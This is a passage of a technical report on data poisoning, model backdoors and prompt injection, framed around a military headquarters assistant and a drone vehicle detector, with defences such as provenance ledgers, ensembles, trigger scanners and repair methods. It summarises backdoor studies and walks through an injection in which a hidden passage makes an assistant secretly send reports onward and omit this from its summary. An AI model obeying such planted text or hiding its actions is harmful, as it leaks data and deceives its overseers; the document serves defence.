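In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next words in each document. There are no labels to falsify, so an attacker instead writes documents that teach the model to produce whatever text follows a trigger. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, which would be hard to plant.

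Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in the experiment that produced the figure of 250 documents, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. They repeated each run three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models (8 × 3 × 3).

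Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. Souly and colleagues gave the finished models ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, where the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

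An average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so the share of the largest model's data is easy to work out:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion × 20 = 260 billion training tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data. This was more than 20 times their share of the larger model's data, but the effect was about the same.

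The slope calculation suggests that this happens because text without the trigger does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the gibberish. The effect therefore depends on how many times the training program processes poisoned text. Souly and colleagues also point to larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

They checked the result on a different behaviour by resuming training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on. Putting many of them in the same batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model then took fewer separate training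 steps on poisoned data.

The fine-tuning results matter more for System A, because its headquarters fine-tuned the model on past staff documents. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the developer's settings. With 1,000 examples, it rose from 20 to 90 as the experimenters cut the learning rate to a sixteenth.

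Someone who once had write access to the headquarters' archive could plausibly have left 90 documents in it. But the staff would notice at once if the model produced gibberish or suddenly switched to German, and an enemy would gain much more from a subtle false assessment, such as a summary that reports one brigade at half its actual strength. Souly and colleagues didn't test anything like this, and they say that more complex behaviour may need more data. Their largest model was also small by 2026 standards. The finding that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant is well supported for crude behaviours across a twentyfold range of training data, but extending it to a frontier model is a reasonable guess.

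### Getting the documents into the training data

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could poison large public training datasets by buying expired web addresses that image datasets still list or by editing Wikipedia. According to Souly and colleagues' summary of that work, an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models.

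That last figure is out of date. It implies that Wikipedia supplied about 4% of Dolma's tokens, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3. The two measures differ, but the gap is too wide to apply the older percentage to a current model.

Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could use the rest of the web through comment sections. A planted comment has to pass several hurdles before it reaches a model, and they estimated each one from real crawled pages:

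| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page survives the filters for format, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All of these | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final collection would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Commercial spammers work at similar volumes. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they don't work for poisoning because the crawlers that gather training text don't capture their contents.

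The estimate has several weaknesses. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on live websites. They replaced existing comments with poison in copies of crawled pages, so their first step counts pages with comments and ignores moderators and spam blockers. They also used only one set of filters, from Dolma 3, and a commercial developer's may be stricter. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed crude poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived with their meaning intact. Rewriting was therefore worst at removing the poison most useful for misleading a headquarters. The Pravda network already publishes such material in bulk.

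### Whether a backdoor survives later training

After pretraining, commercial developers train a model in further stages to follow instructions, to prefer some answers over others and often to use tools. If those later stages erased backdoors from pretraining, poisoned web data would pose much less risk to System A.

Souly and colleagues found that further training can weaken a backdoor. When they trained the poisoned Pythia model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, its language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. Correcting the behaviour directly was faster. After 100 or more examples of German questions with English answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's backdoor worked less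 than 30% of the time. But direct correction requires knowing what the backdoor does, and a headquarters that suspects one usually won't know.

Hu, Hu and colleagues obtained a more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then used clean data to train each model to act as an agent that types commands into a computer. This training used worked examples, then comparisons between better and worse answers, then practice on tasks that software could mark automatically. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that would give the attacker control of the machine.

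The backdoor remained after all of the later training stages. Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger, a rare string that the attacker has to plant in something the agent reads, and an ordinary string that already appears in the intended victim's file names. After all training, the success rate for the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.7% with the ordinary string and 10.5% with the rare one. For the smallest model, the rates were 13.1% and 2.1%. The poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on ordinary test tasks, and their scores on general benchmarks stayed within a point of a clean model's.

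Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the command at least once, so the headline rate of 92.7% is not the chance that a single encounter goes wrong. If every prompt had the same odds, 92.7% over 32 tries would correspond to about 8% per try, and 10.5% to about 0.35%. Counting this way is fair for an agent that meets the trigger many times a day, as System A might.

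Hu and colleagues also used far more poisoned documents than the earlier study, about 500,000 at 0.1% of the data. When they cut this to 2,500, with the rare string and the largest model, the agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries. That is ten times the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, with far less effect, so the figure of 250 shouldn't be quoted for attacks that make an agent act. Hu and colleagues made only one run at that level and attribute some of the variation in their low-dose results to chance. Because they gave every model size the same amount of data, their experiment shows that larger models are more vulnerable to a given dose, but not whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data. The experiment is also not fully independent of the 2025 study, since Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both.

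Graf and colleagues found almost the opposite trend for a subtler kind of poison. They planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, without any trigger, and measured how often the model preferred the favoured company. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised that rate from 52.5% to 71.5%. Fine-tuning on clean data lowered it to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, and the largest kept under 15%.

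Several differences could explain why one effect grew with size and the other faded. Later training keeps adjusting the answers that a general bias affects, but clean data has little to correct when the trigger never appears in it. The form of the poison may matter too. Graf and colleagues planted questions with answers, whereas Hu and colleagues got their strongest results from ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact. When Hu and colleagues planted imitation conversations instead, the success rate for the ordinary string in the largest model dropped from 92.7% to 3.2%. The case that should most worry a headquarters is a plausible false assessment that appears only with a trigger, and no published experiment has yet planted one and then put the model through full commercial training.

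Earlier studies also disagree. According to Souly and colleagues, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors planted by fine-tuning were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, while Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors for bypassing a model's refusals mostly did not survive. Later training may remove a backdoor, but a buyer of a commercial model should not count on it.

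### Image recognisers

In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues digitally added stickers to stop signs in a set of training pictures and changed the labels, so that the trained model misread a stop sign whenever it had the sticker. Fendley and colleagues call this the first poisoning of a deep neural network. Most later work has also studied image classification, in which the model gives one label to a whole picture. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, attributes this focus to the fact that standard benchmarks are readily available.

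System B is an object detector, so it has the harder task of finding each vehicle, drawing a box around it and naming it. An attacker can make it mislabel a marked vehicle or fail to detect it. A missed vehicle is worse for a reconnaissance unit, because an analyst may question an odd label but has nothing to question when there is no box.

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tested both attacks on three detectors, using a standard collection of everyday photographs. They compared attacks that alter only the training data with their own method, in which the attacker also controls the training program. The clean score here is mean average precision, a mark out of 100 for finding and naming objects correctly. "Vanished" is the share of marked objects that the detector failed to report.

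| Detector | Clean score, no attack | Altered data only (one earlier method) | Control of training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2 | Score 37.6, vanished 29% | Score 38.0, vanished 97% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | Score 20.4, vanished 44% | Score 36.1, vanished 98% |
| DINO | 50.4 | Score 41.6, vanished 98% | Score 44.4, vanished 98% |

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that altered data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector. Their conclusion holds for the first two detectors, and on the second the attack also ruined the clean score. It holds less well for DINO, which missed nearly every marked object after training on altered data. The attack also lowered DINO's clean score by about nine points, but a buyer would notice the drop only by comparing the model with an unpoisoned version.

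Earlier claims that attacks can make detectors mislabel objects also look weaker. One older attack made detectors give marked objects the attacker's label more than 99% of the time, but Dunnett and colleagues found that the detectors also reported the true label in 45% to 76% of cases. In those cases, a drone operator would have seen one box labelled "bus" and another labelled "tanker" on the same vehicle.

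Based on these results, a reliable backdoor in System B is more likely to come from the contractor that runs the training, or from an intruder in its network, than from any single labeller. Labellers are still a risk, particularly with a detector like DINO.

Overhead imagery has had less attention than street scenes. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) applied backdoors to models that classify scenes and map land use from above. It poisoned 30% of the training data, which only someone in charge of the dataset could do, and added the triggers to the image files digitally.

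A trigger painted on a moving truck has to be recognisable despite mud, shadow, distance and camera angle, whereas one added to an image file is always sharp and the right size. If each pixel of a drone's picture covers 5 centimetres of ground, a mark half a metre wide spans 10 pixels. At 25 centimetres per pixel, it spans 2, which may be too few for the model to pick out. Dunnett and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which backdoors trained with computer-drawn triggers did poorly on photographs of real traffic signs. They report that their own method, also tested on traffic signs, carries over to physical triggers better than earlier ones. *DETOUR* (2026) describes a backdoor for object detectors with printable triggers that work at different positions and scales, and claims consistent performance.

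Neither result comes from a drone observing military vehicles from above. In the closest physical work, a different attack was tested. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) used patches designed to fool an unpoisoned aerial vehicle detector. It focuses on the patches' loss of effect between the computer and real aerial photographs, and lists distance, viewing angle, light and weather among the causes. A backdoor may work better than a patch in these conditions, because a poisoned model has learned to respond to its trigger. An enemy relying on a backdoor would still be risking vehicles and crews on a trigger that it might never have tested against the real drone.

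According to *SRAW-Attack* (2026), recognisers trained on radar images tend to rely more on the clutter around a target than on the target itself. The paper's attack alters the inputs to a trained model rather than its training data, so it is only indirect evidence about poisoning. But if a recogniser relies on the background, a poisoner might be able to put the trigger in the terrain beside a vehicle, where an inspector would be less likely to look.

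## Checking data and models for poisoning, and repairing them

A developer has the most control over poisoning before training starts, and less at every later step. The steps, in order, are to choose the sources, record where each item came from, sign and hash the dataset, screen the examples, control the labellers, train with safeguards, test the finished model, approve it, and keep clean copies.

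Two sets of official guidance cover most of these steps. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint advice from the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cyber defence agency CISA and their Australian, British and New Zealand counterparts. Its intended readers include defence contractors and owners of national security systems. The second covers the whole AI supply chain and comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), which revised and expanded an earlier publication together with the NSA and agencies from six other countries. The NSA posted it as an information sheet, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC-NZ, dates the new version to 6 March 2026 and hosts the full text as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*.

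### Choosing sources and keeping records

The NSA and its partners estimate that about $1,000 often buys enough expired web addresses to poison a public image collection, and that $60 is enough for one large collection. They recommend that the publisher supply a hash of every picture. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can poison a copy by editing a page just beforehand. Wikipedia could copy pages in random order or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them, though a subtle edit may still get past the reviewer.

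Pages gathered by a web crawler have no publisher to check them and no original version to hash. The agencies suggest accepting a crawled picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This would stop someone with one website, but the Pravda network publishes the same material on many sites. A developer would therefore have to count independent publishers, which is much harder than counting sites. The same guidance advises organisations that lack the staff for such checks not to use crawled data at all. System B's developers could follow that advice by using their own drone footage and pictures from a few known sellers, but System A's headquarters can't, because the supplier has already trained the base model.

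Each accepted item needs a provenance record. The agencies recommend a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't change or delete old ones unnoticed. For one of System B's pictures, the first entry might give the picture's flight, camera, date and hash. The labeller who draws a box on the picture signs a second entry, and the engineer who crops it signs a third. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the database.

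The ledger is most useful after something has gone wrong. If the developer learns that a thief used one labeller's account in March, it can list every picture that account touched that month and retrain the model without them.

### What a signature guarantees

A signature on a dataset, like one on weights, reveals only changes made after signing, as NCSC-NZ points out. If a labeller marks 40 tankers as buses on Monday and the developer signs the dataset on Tuesday, every later signature check will pass.

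Confidence that the data was sound when signed depends on who examined it, how, and how much of it they examined. An approval file should record the signature and the inspection separately, so that nobody treats one as evidence of the other.

The amount of inspection matters because a small sample is likely to miss a small attack. If 40 of 100,000 pictures have false labels, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample is approximately:

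chance = 1 − (1 − sample size ÷ 100,000)^40

If 40 of 100,000 pictures have false labels, a random sample of 500 has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 7,200. Reviewers can check fewer pictures by concentrating on labels that would help an enemy, such as civilian ones. If all 40 false labels are among 5,000 pictures labelled "bus", a random sample of 360 of those pictures gives the same 95% chance. These checks depend on reviewers recognising a false label on sight, so they don't protect against clean-label poisoning, in which the labels look correct.

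### Screening examples and controlling labellers

Outlier filtering looks for examples that don't resemble others with the same label. A program runs every picture through an image model, records its features, and measures how far they are from the average for that label. The 40 tankers would probably stand out among the buses. The method requires the training data and a reasonably good model to compute the features. The NSA and its partners recommend filtering before every training or fine-tuning run, including small updates.

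A picture of a burnt-out bus is also an outlier, but a recogniser that will fly over a battlefield needs some such pictures in its training data. The filter should therefore send unusual pictures to a person instead of deleting them. Filtering may also miss clean-label poison whose features the filtering model classes as normal. It works even less well on text, because a false assessment in System A's archive, written in the usual staff format, may not differ from genuine ones in any way a program can measure.

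The simplest control on labellers is to assign pictures at random and have two people label some of them. If ten people share the work equally, a corrupt labeller sees about a tenth of the marked tankers, so an attacker would have to get about 400 of them into the collection for that labeller to mislabel 40. The developer can also mix in pictures whose correct labels are known, though these catch carelessness better than sabotage.

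Developers shouldn't rely on extra clean data to dilute a backdoor, although the 2025 guidance advises adding it until it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" the poison. Souly and colleagues later found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor across a wide range of dataset sizes. Extra clean data does help against random wrong labels.

### Training several models on different data

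Both sets of guidance recommend ensembles, which are groups of models whose answers a program compares. System B's developers could divide their pictures into five groups, train a recogniser on each, and accept the majority's label. They should keep all the pictures from one seller or labeller in the same group, so that a poisoner who controls one source can change only one vote in five. If they divided the pictures at random, all five recognisers would receive some of the 40 marked tankers and might learn the same backdoor.

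Each recogniser in the ensemble learns from only a fifth of the data, so it may do worse on rare vehicles. A drone may also lack the computing power to run five models. The developers could instead use the ensemble only on the ground, to find which pictures the models disagree about and which source to investigate.

### Searching a finished model

A buyer often receives a model without its training data. From 2020, the TrojAI programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tested ways to examine such models. Its evaluators trained clean and poisoned models, gave some to competing research teams, and kept the rest on a sealed server to test the teams' detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) describes two main approaches.

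Weight analysis computes statistics from a model's weights and compares them with those of known clean and poisoned models. It is fast and needs no inputs, but it requires a reference collection of similar models and becomes much less effective as models grow. It works better when the defender also has the clean model from which the suspect one was fine-tuned and can examine only the differences. System A's headquarters could check its own fine-tuning this way, but the comparison would not reveal a backdoor in the supplier's base model, because both files would contain it.

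Trigger inversion works backwards from each possible answer. For the label "bus", a program searches for a patch that makes the model call every picture a bus:

choose the patch that minimises: error on patched pictures, scored against "bus" + λ × size of the patch

The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. The program adjusts the patch in small steps, much as training adjusts weights, but keeps the model's weights fixed. It then repeats the search for every other label. If most labels need a patch covering a fifth of the picture but "bus" needs only a hundredth, the defender should suspect a backdoor. The search requires access to the weights, a set of clean pictures and a lot of computing time. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models.

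It also produces false alarms, because clean models can learn shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grass, and a small patch may exploit a shortcut just as it would a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans". The distinction matters less for System B, because if a small patch makes the drone's recogniser miss trucks, the recogniser needs fixing whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

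A search for patches can also miss a trigger that involves no visible mark. In one TrojAI simulation, for example, evaluators trained a wheeled robot to seek out an obstacle when other moving objects followed or flanked it in a particular pattern.

TrojAI scored detectors mainly by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. While preparing a round on models that detect malicious Android apps, the evaluators found that the best existing method scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the hardest attack.

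An AUC combines detections and false alarms in one number, which makes it hard for a buyer to use. If the scores of clean and poisoned models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.87 that is set to wrongly flag 5% of clean models would find about 48% of poisoned ones. With an AUC of 0.62, it would find about 11%. Buyers should ask for the detection and false-alarm rates at the setting they will use, and for results on models the seller had never seen, because several TrojAI detectors did better on the released models than on the sealed ones. Teams also had to do a lot of work to adapt detectors from images to text.

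### Scanners for language models

Trigger inversion is much harder for a language model, because the search covers combinations of tens of thousands of possible tokens. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's largest models. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that narrows the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, observed that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoning data, often including the trigger. The scanner has three main stages:

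1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. With luck, some contain fragments of the poisoning data.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in those outputs.
3. It puts each recurring string in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable and change what the model writes.

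The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful behaviour.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models were relatively small and open, and the researchers had done the poisoning themselves. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs the weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The later stages search what the model leaks in the first stage, so they have nothing to search if it leaks nothing.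 *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later tried the first stage's idea on a different backdoor, and only 1 of 512 outputs was related to that backdoor.

A subtle backdoor in System A would be a difficult case because its false assessments would vary with the report. TrojAI's evaluators showed that a backdoor's output can vary in this way. They trained a model to answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product, and the model wrote a new advertisement to suit each question.

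Other methods inspect a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that features extracted from these numbers almost perfectly separated prompts with a trigger from ordinary ones in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but the experimenters already knew the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that many activation methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a buyer won't have.

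The activation method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors* produces clues without setting off the backdoor. For a model whose trigger used the word "deployment", it ranked a group of phrases about deployment highest. An investigator would then know the trigger's subject but would still have to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the case where the investigator already knows the harmful behaviour and is looking for a trigger that depends on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

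Tests of an agent must also cover its actions. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a poisoned agent that gives the user the same answer with or without the trigger, but makes an extra, hidden tool call when the trigger is present. A tester who reads only System A's summaries would miss this. The tester needs software outside the model to log every message, search and file request.

### What an alarm means when few models are poisoned

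Suppose a military buys 1,000 models, of which 5 are poisoned, and scans them all. The share of alarms that are real depends on the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f and the share of models that are poisoned, p:

real share of alarms = d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, or about 88%. Its false-alarm rate is much less certain, because a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13 clean models in the test. The table shows the average result for three possible false-alarm rates.

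| False-alarm rate | Poisoned models found | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 2% | 4.4 | 20 | 18% |
| 21% | 4.4 | 209 | 2% |

Even with a 2% false-alarm rate, more than four out of five alarms are false. The scan would still be worth running, because the military could investigate 24 models closely instead of 1,000. It should quarantine each flagged model and test it again, since rejecting them all would waste money and might push units towards models that nobody had scanned. The second test should use a method as different as possible from the first, because two similar scanners may react to the same harmless quirk.

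A clean result is also easy to overrate. At the 2% rate, a model that passes has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being poisoned, compared with 1 in 200 before the scan. This assumes attackers use backdoors like the ones in the test. A capable intelligence service can download published scanners and keep adjusting its poison until the scanners find nothing.

### Approving a model and keeping clean copies

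NCSC-NZ recommends keeping a registry of approved models and testing every new version before adding it. Each entry should list the datasets, base model and software used to build the model. This list is called an AI bill of materials, and it lets a military find every affected system if a dataset turns out to be poisoned. The entry should also include a hash of the weights file for later start-up checks.

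Developers should sign the weights as soon as training ends, because someone can still tamper with a model trained on clean data. Reese and colleagues describe a way to plant a backdoor by editing the weights directly, using just 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, with success rates often near 100%. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this backdoor. Some file formats also let a model file run hidden code when someone loads it, so NCSC-NZ recommends formats that hold only weights.

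The developer should keep signed copies of the raw data, labels, training code, test set and each approved model on storage that the training team can't alter. The test set needs as much protection as the model, because if an attacker changes its expected answers, comparisons between old and new versions of the model become unreliable.

### Repairing a poisoned model

The main repairs differ in cost and in how well anyone can show that they worked.

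| Repair | Cost | Evidence that the backdoor is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from a clean copy | A full training run, plus the data and records | Strongest, if the developer has found all the poison |
| Further training on clean data | Moderate | Mixed: some backdoors fade and others survive |
| Pruning | Low, but often some loss of accuracy | Weak unless the developer can test the trigger |
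| Unlearning | Low once someone has found the trigger | Good for that trigger, little for any other |

Retraining means training the model again without the suspect data, starting from new random weights or from an earlier model that predates the poison. This is practical for System B because image recognisers for drones are small. The headquarters that runs System A can't retrain a commercial language model from scratch, but it can go back to the supplier's original weights and repeat its own fine-tuning without the suspect documents. That removes poison that came from the staff archive, but not any that came from the supplier.

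Further training on clean data is the most tempting repair because it doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it doesn't always work. In the previous section's experiments, one fine-tuned backdoor almost disappeared and another survived every later stage. Adversarial training, which trains a model against bad behaviour using inputs chosen to provoke it, can also backfire. Reese and colleagues cite work in which it sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, making the behaviour harder to find. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions a backdoor that fine-tuning itself activates. A headquarters should therefore repeat its tests after every round of fine-tuning, even if the model passed beforehand.

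Pruning removes parts of the network that seem to serve only the backdoor. A developer runs clean examples through the model and deletes the units that are rarely active. This depends on the backdoor having its own units. *LLM Forensics* found that the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so deleting them could leave the harmful response in place for another input to set off.

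Unlearning trains the model to give correct answers when the trigger is present. If System B's developers knew about the mark, they could add correctly labeled pictures of marked tankers to the training data. This takes little work and is easy to test, but an attacker may have planted several triggers.

TrojAI scored repairs with a measure it called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the attack success rate removed × share of ordinary performance kept

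A perfect repair scores 1. A repair that cut the attack success rate from 90% to 9% and ordinary performance from 60% to 54% would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The best result on language models was 0.52, roughly the score for halving the attack success rate without harming the model. Two of the seven leaderboard entries left the models scoring about 25% and 23% on a four-option multiple-choice test, no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

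These results support retraining wherever the developer has clean data and enough resources. After any repair, testers should measure the attack success rate with the known trigger and variations of it, and compare it with the rate for a model that never had the backdoor. If nobody knows the trigger, they can't make that measurement, and the repaired model's good behaviour doesn't show that the repair worked, because the poisoned model passed the same kind of test.

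Replacing the weights may not be enough to repair an agent. Matsuoka points out that similar hidden behaviour can come from an agent's memory, retrieved documents or plug-ins. If System A's archive still contains the document that caused the problem, the new model may soon read it too.

### When the supplier won't disclose its training data

The NSA and its partners advise buyers to ask the developer to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material, and to be cautious about a model without that assurance. Because the certificate covers only known material, a developer that never looked for poison could sign it honestly. A buyer should also ask how the developer filtered its data and what evidence it has that the filters work. The developer can answer both questions without handing over the data.

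The buyer can use the Microsoft scanner and weight analysis only if the supplier delivers the weights. If the supplier offers only a connection to its servers, the buyer could ask it to run a scanner itself and report the result along with the scanner's detection and false-alarm rates, or to let an independent laboratory examine the weights under a confidentiality agreement. The contract should require the supplier to report any poisoning it discovers later.

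The headquarters can still control the data it adds by screening the documents used to fine-tune System A and signing the approved set. It can also give a sample of incoming reports to a second model from another developer and have staff examine serious disagreements. Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence, because both developers probably trained on many of the same web pages, so the same planted claim could have reached both.

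## How prompt injection takes over a deployed model

Prompt injection works even on a model whose weights and training data haven't been tampered with. The attacker changes only what the model reads while it is in use, so signed datasets and backdoor scanners don't reveal the attack.

### Orders and reading matter in one stream

When a staff officer asks System A to summarise the night's reports, the software around the model assembles one long text, called a prompt. The prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the officer's request and the reports. The software converts all of it into tokens, and the model calculates how likely each possible next token is:

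probability of the next token = f(standing instructions + tools + request + reports + answer so far)

The plus signs mean the software joins the pieces end to end. The model picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until it has written an answer or a request to use a tool.

Nothing in that calculation forces the model to treat a report differently from an instruction. Developers put special markers between the parts of the input and train the model to give some parts priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey an order in a report. Developers can't train it to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because an officer who asks it to complete a form wants it to follow the instructions printed on the form.

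Web engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's surname, so a visitor who types a command into the surname box can get the database to run it. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with an empty slot and sends the surname separately. The database never runs what arrives in the slot, even if it looks like a command.

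David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent of the remedy for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or mark which text is data, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between instructions and data. He therefore thinks that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

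He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its special permissions for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy. For a language model, he advises organisations to assume that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model can call, and to find another technology if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

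His argument applies to current models, but a future design might process trusted and untrusted text separately. A headquarters would also need experiments to find out how often an attack will work, because his argument doesn't cover that.

### From an incoming report to an unauthorised message

An attack on System A could go as follows:

1. The attacker publishes a post about shelling near a border town and adds a passage meant for any AI assistant that reads it. White or tiny lettering can hide the passage from people.
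2. An allied liaison officer copies the post into a report, and the hidden passage comes with it.
3. A staff officer asks System A about the border. The retrieval program selects the allied report because it covers the right subject, and places its full text in the prompt.
4. The passage is laid out like a headquarters procedure. It directs that reports about this area go to an additional address and that the summary leave out the transfer.
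5. The model calculates its next tokens from the whole prompt. If the passage has made a message request likely enough, the model writes one in the agreed format and fills it with text from a sensitive report.
6. The surrounding software recognises a valid request from an assistant that has permission to send messages, and sends it.
7. The model goes on to write an accurate summary of the shelling.

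The staff officer receives a good answer and has no reason to look further. The message appears in the tool-use log, but only someone who reads the log will find it.

The attack can fail at several of these steps. The allied officer might paraphrase the post instead of copying it, or the model might ignore the passage. The attacker probably doesn't know how System A's message tool works and may have to try many versions. David C points out that this gives defenders a chance to detect the attack, because a run of failed tool requests can reveal that someone is refining it.

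### Planted falsehoods

A document can also mislead System A without containing an instruction. Suppose a web page falsely reports that a bridge has collapsed. The model summarises the page correctly, and the staff send a convoy the long way round. The log of tool use shows no unusual activity.

A defender can tell a planted instruction from a planted falsehood by imagining a careful human analyst reading the same page. The analyst might well believe that the bridge was down, because good information about it is scarce, but wouldn't follow an instruction on the page to email a secret report to a stranger. That instruction works by exploiting a weakness of language models.

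A false document has to be retrieved before it can do harm. An attacker who can guess the question can write a page that answers it in almost the same words, which puts the page near the top of the results. A genuine engineering report that mentions the bridge once, in its ninth paragraph, may rank lower, because the ranking measures relevance and not truth. If the program passes on five passages and the attacker wrote four of them, the model receives what looks like agreement between sources.

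The remedies also differ. Taking away System A's ability to send messages would block the leak, and requiring a second, independent source would help with the false claim about the bridge in the summary, but neither would fix the other problem.

Some attacks combine the two. An attacker might plant an instruction for the model to leave out every report that the bridge is intact, and the summary would look the same as one based on a false report. An investigator could tell the difference only by reading everything the model received, so the headquarters should keep the complete prompt as well as the answer.

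### EchoLeak

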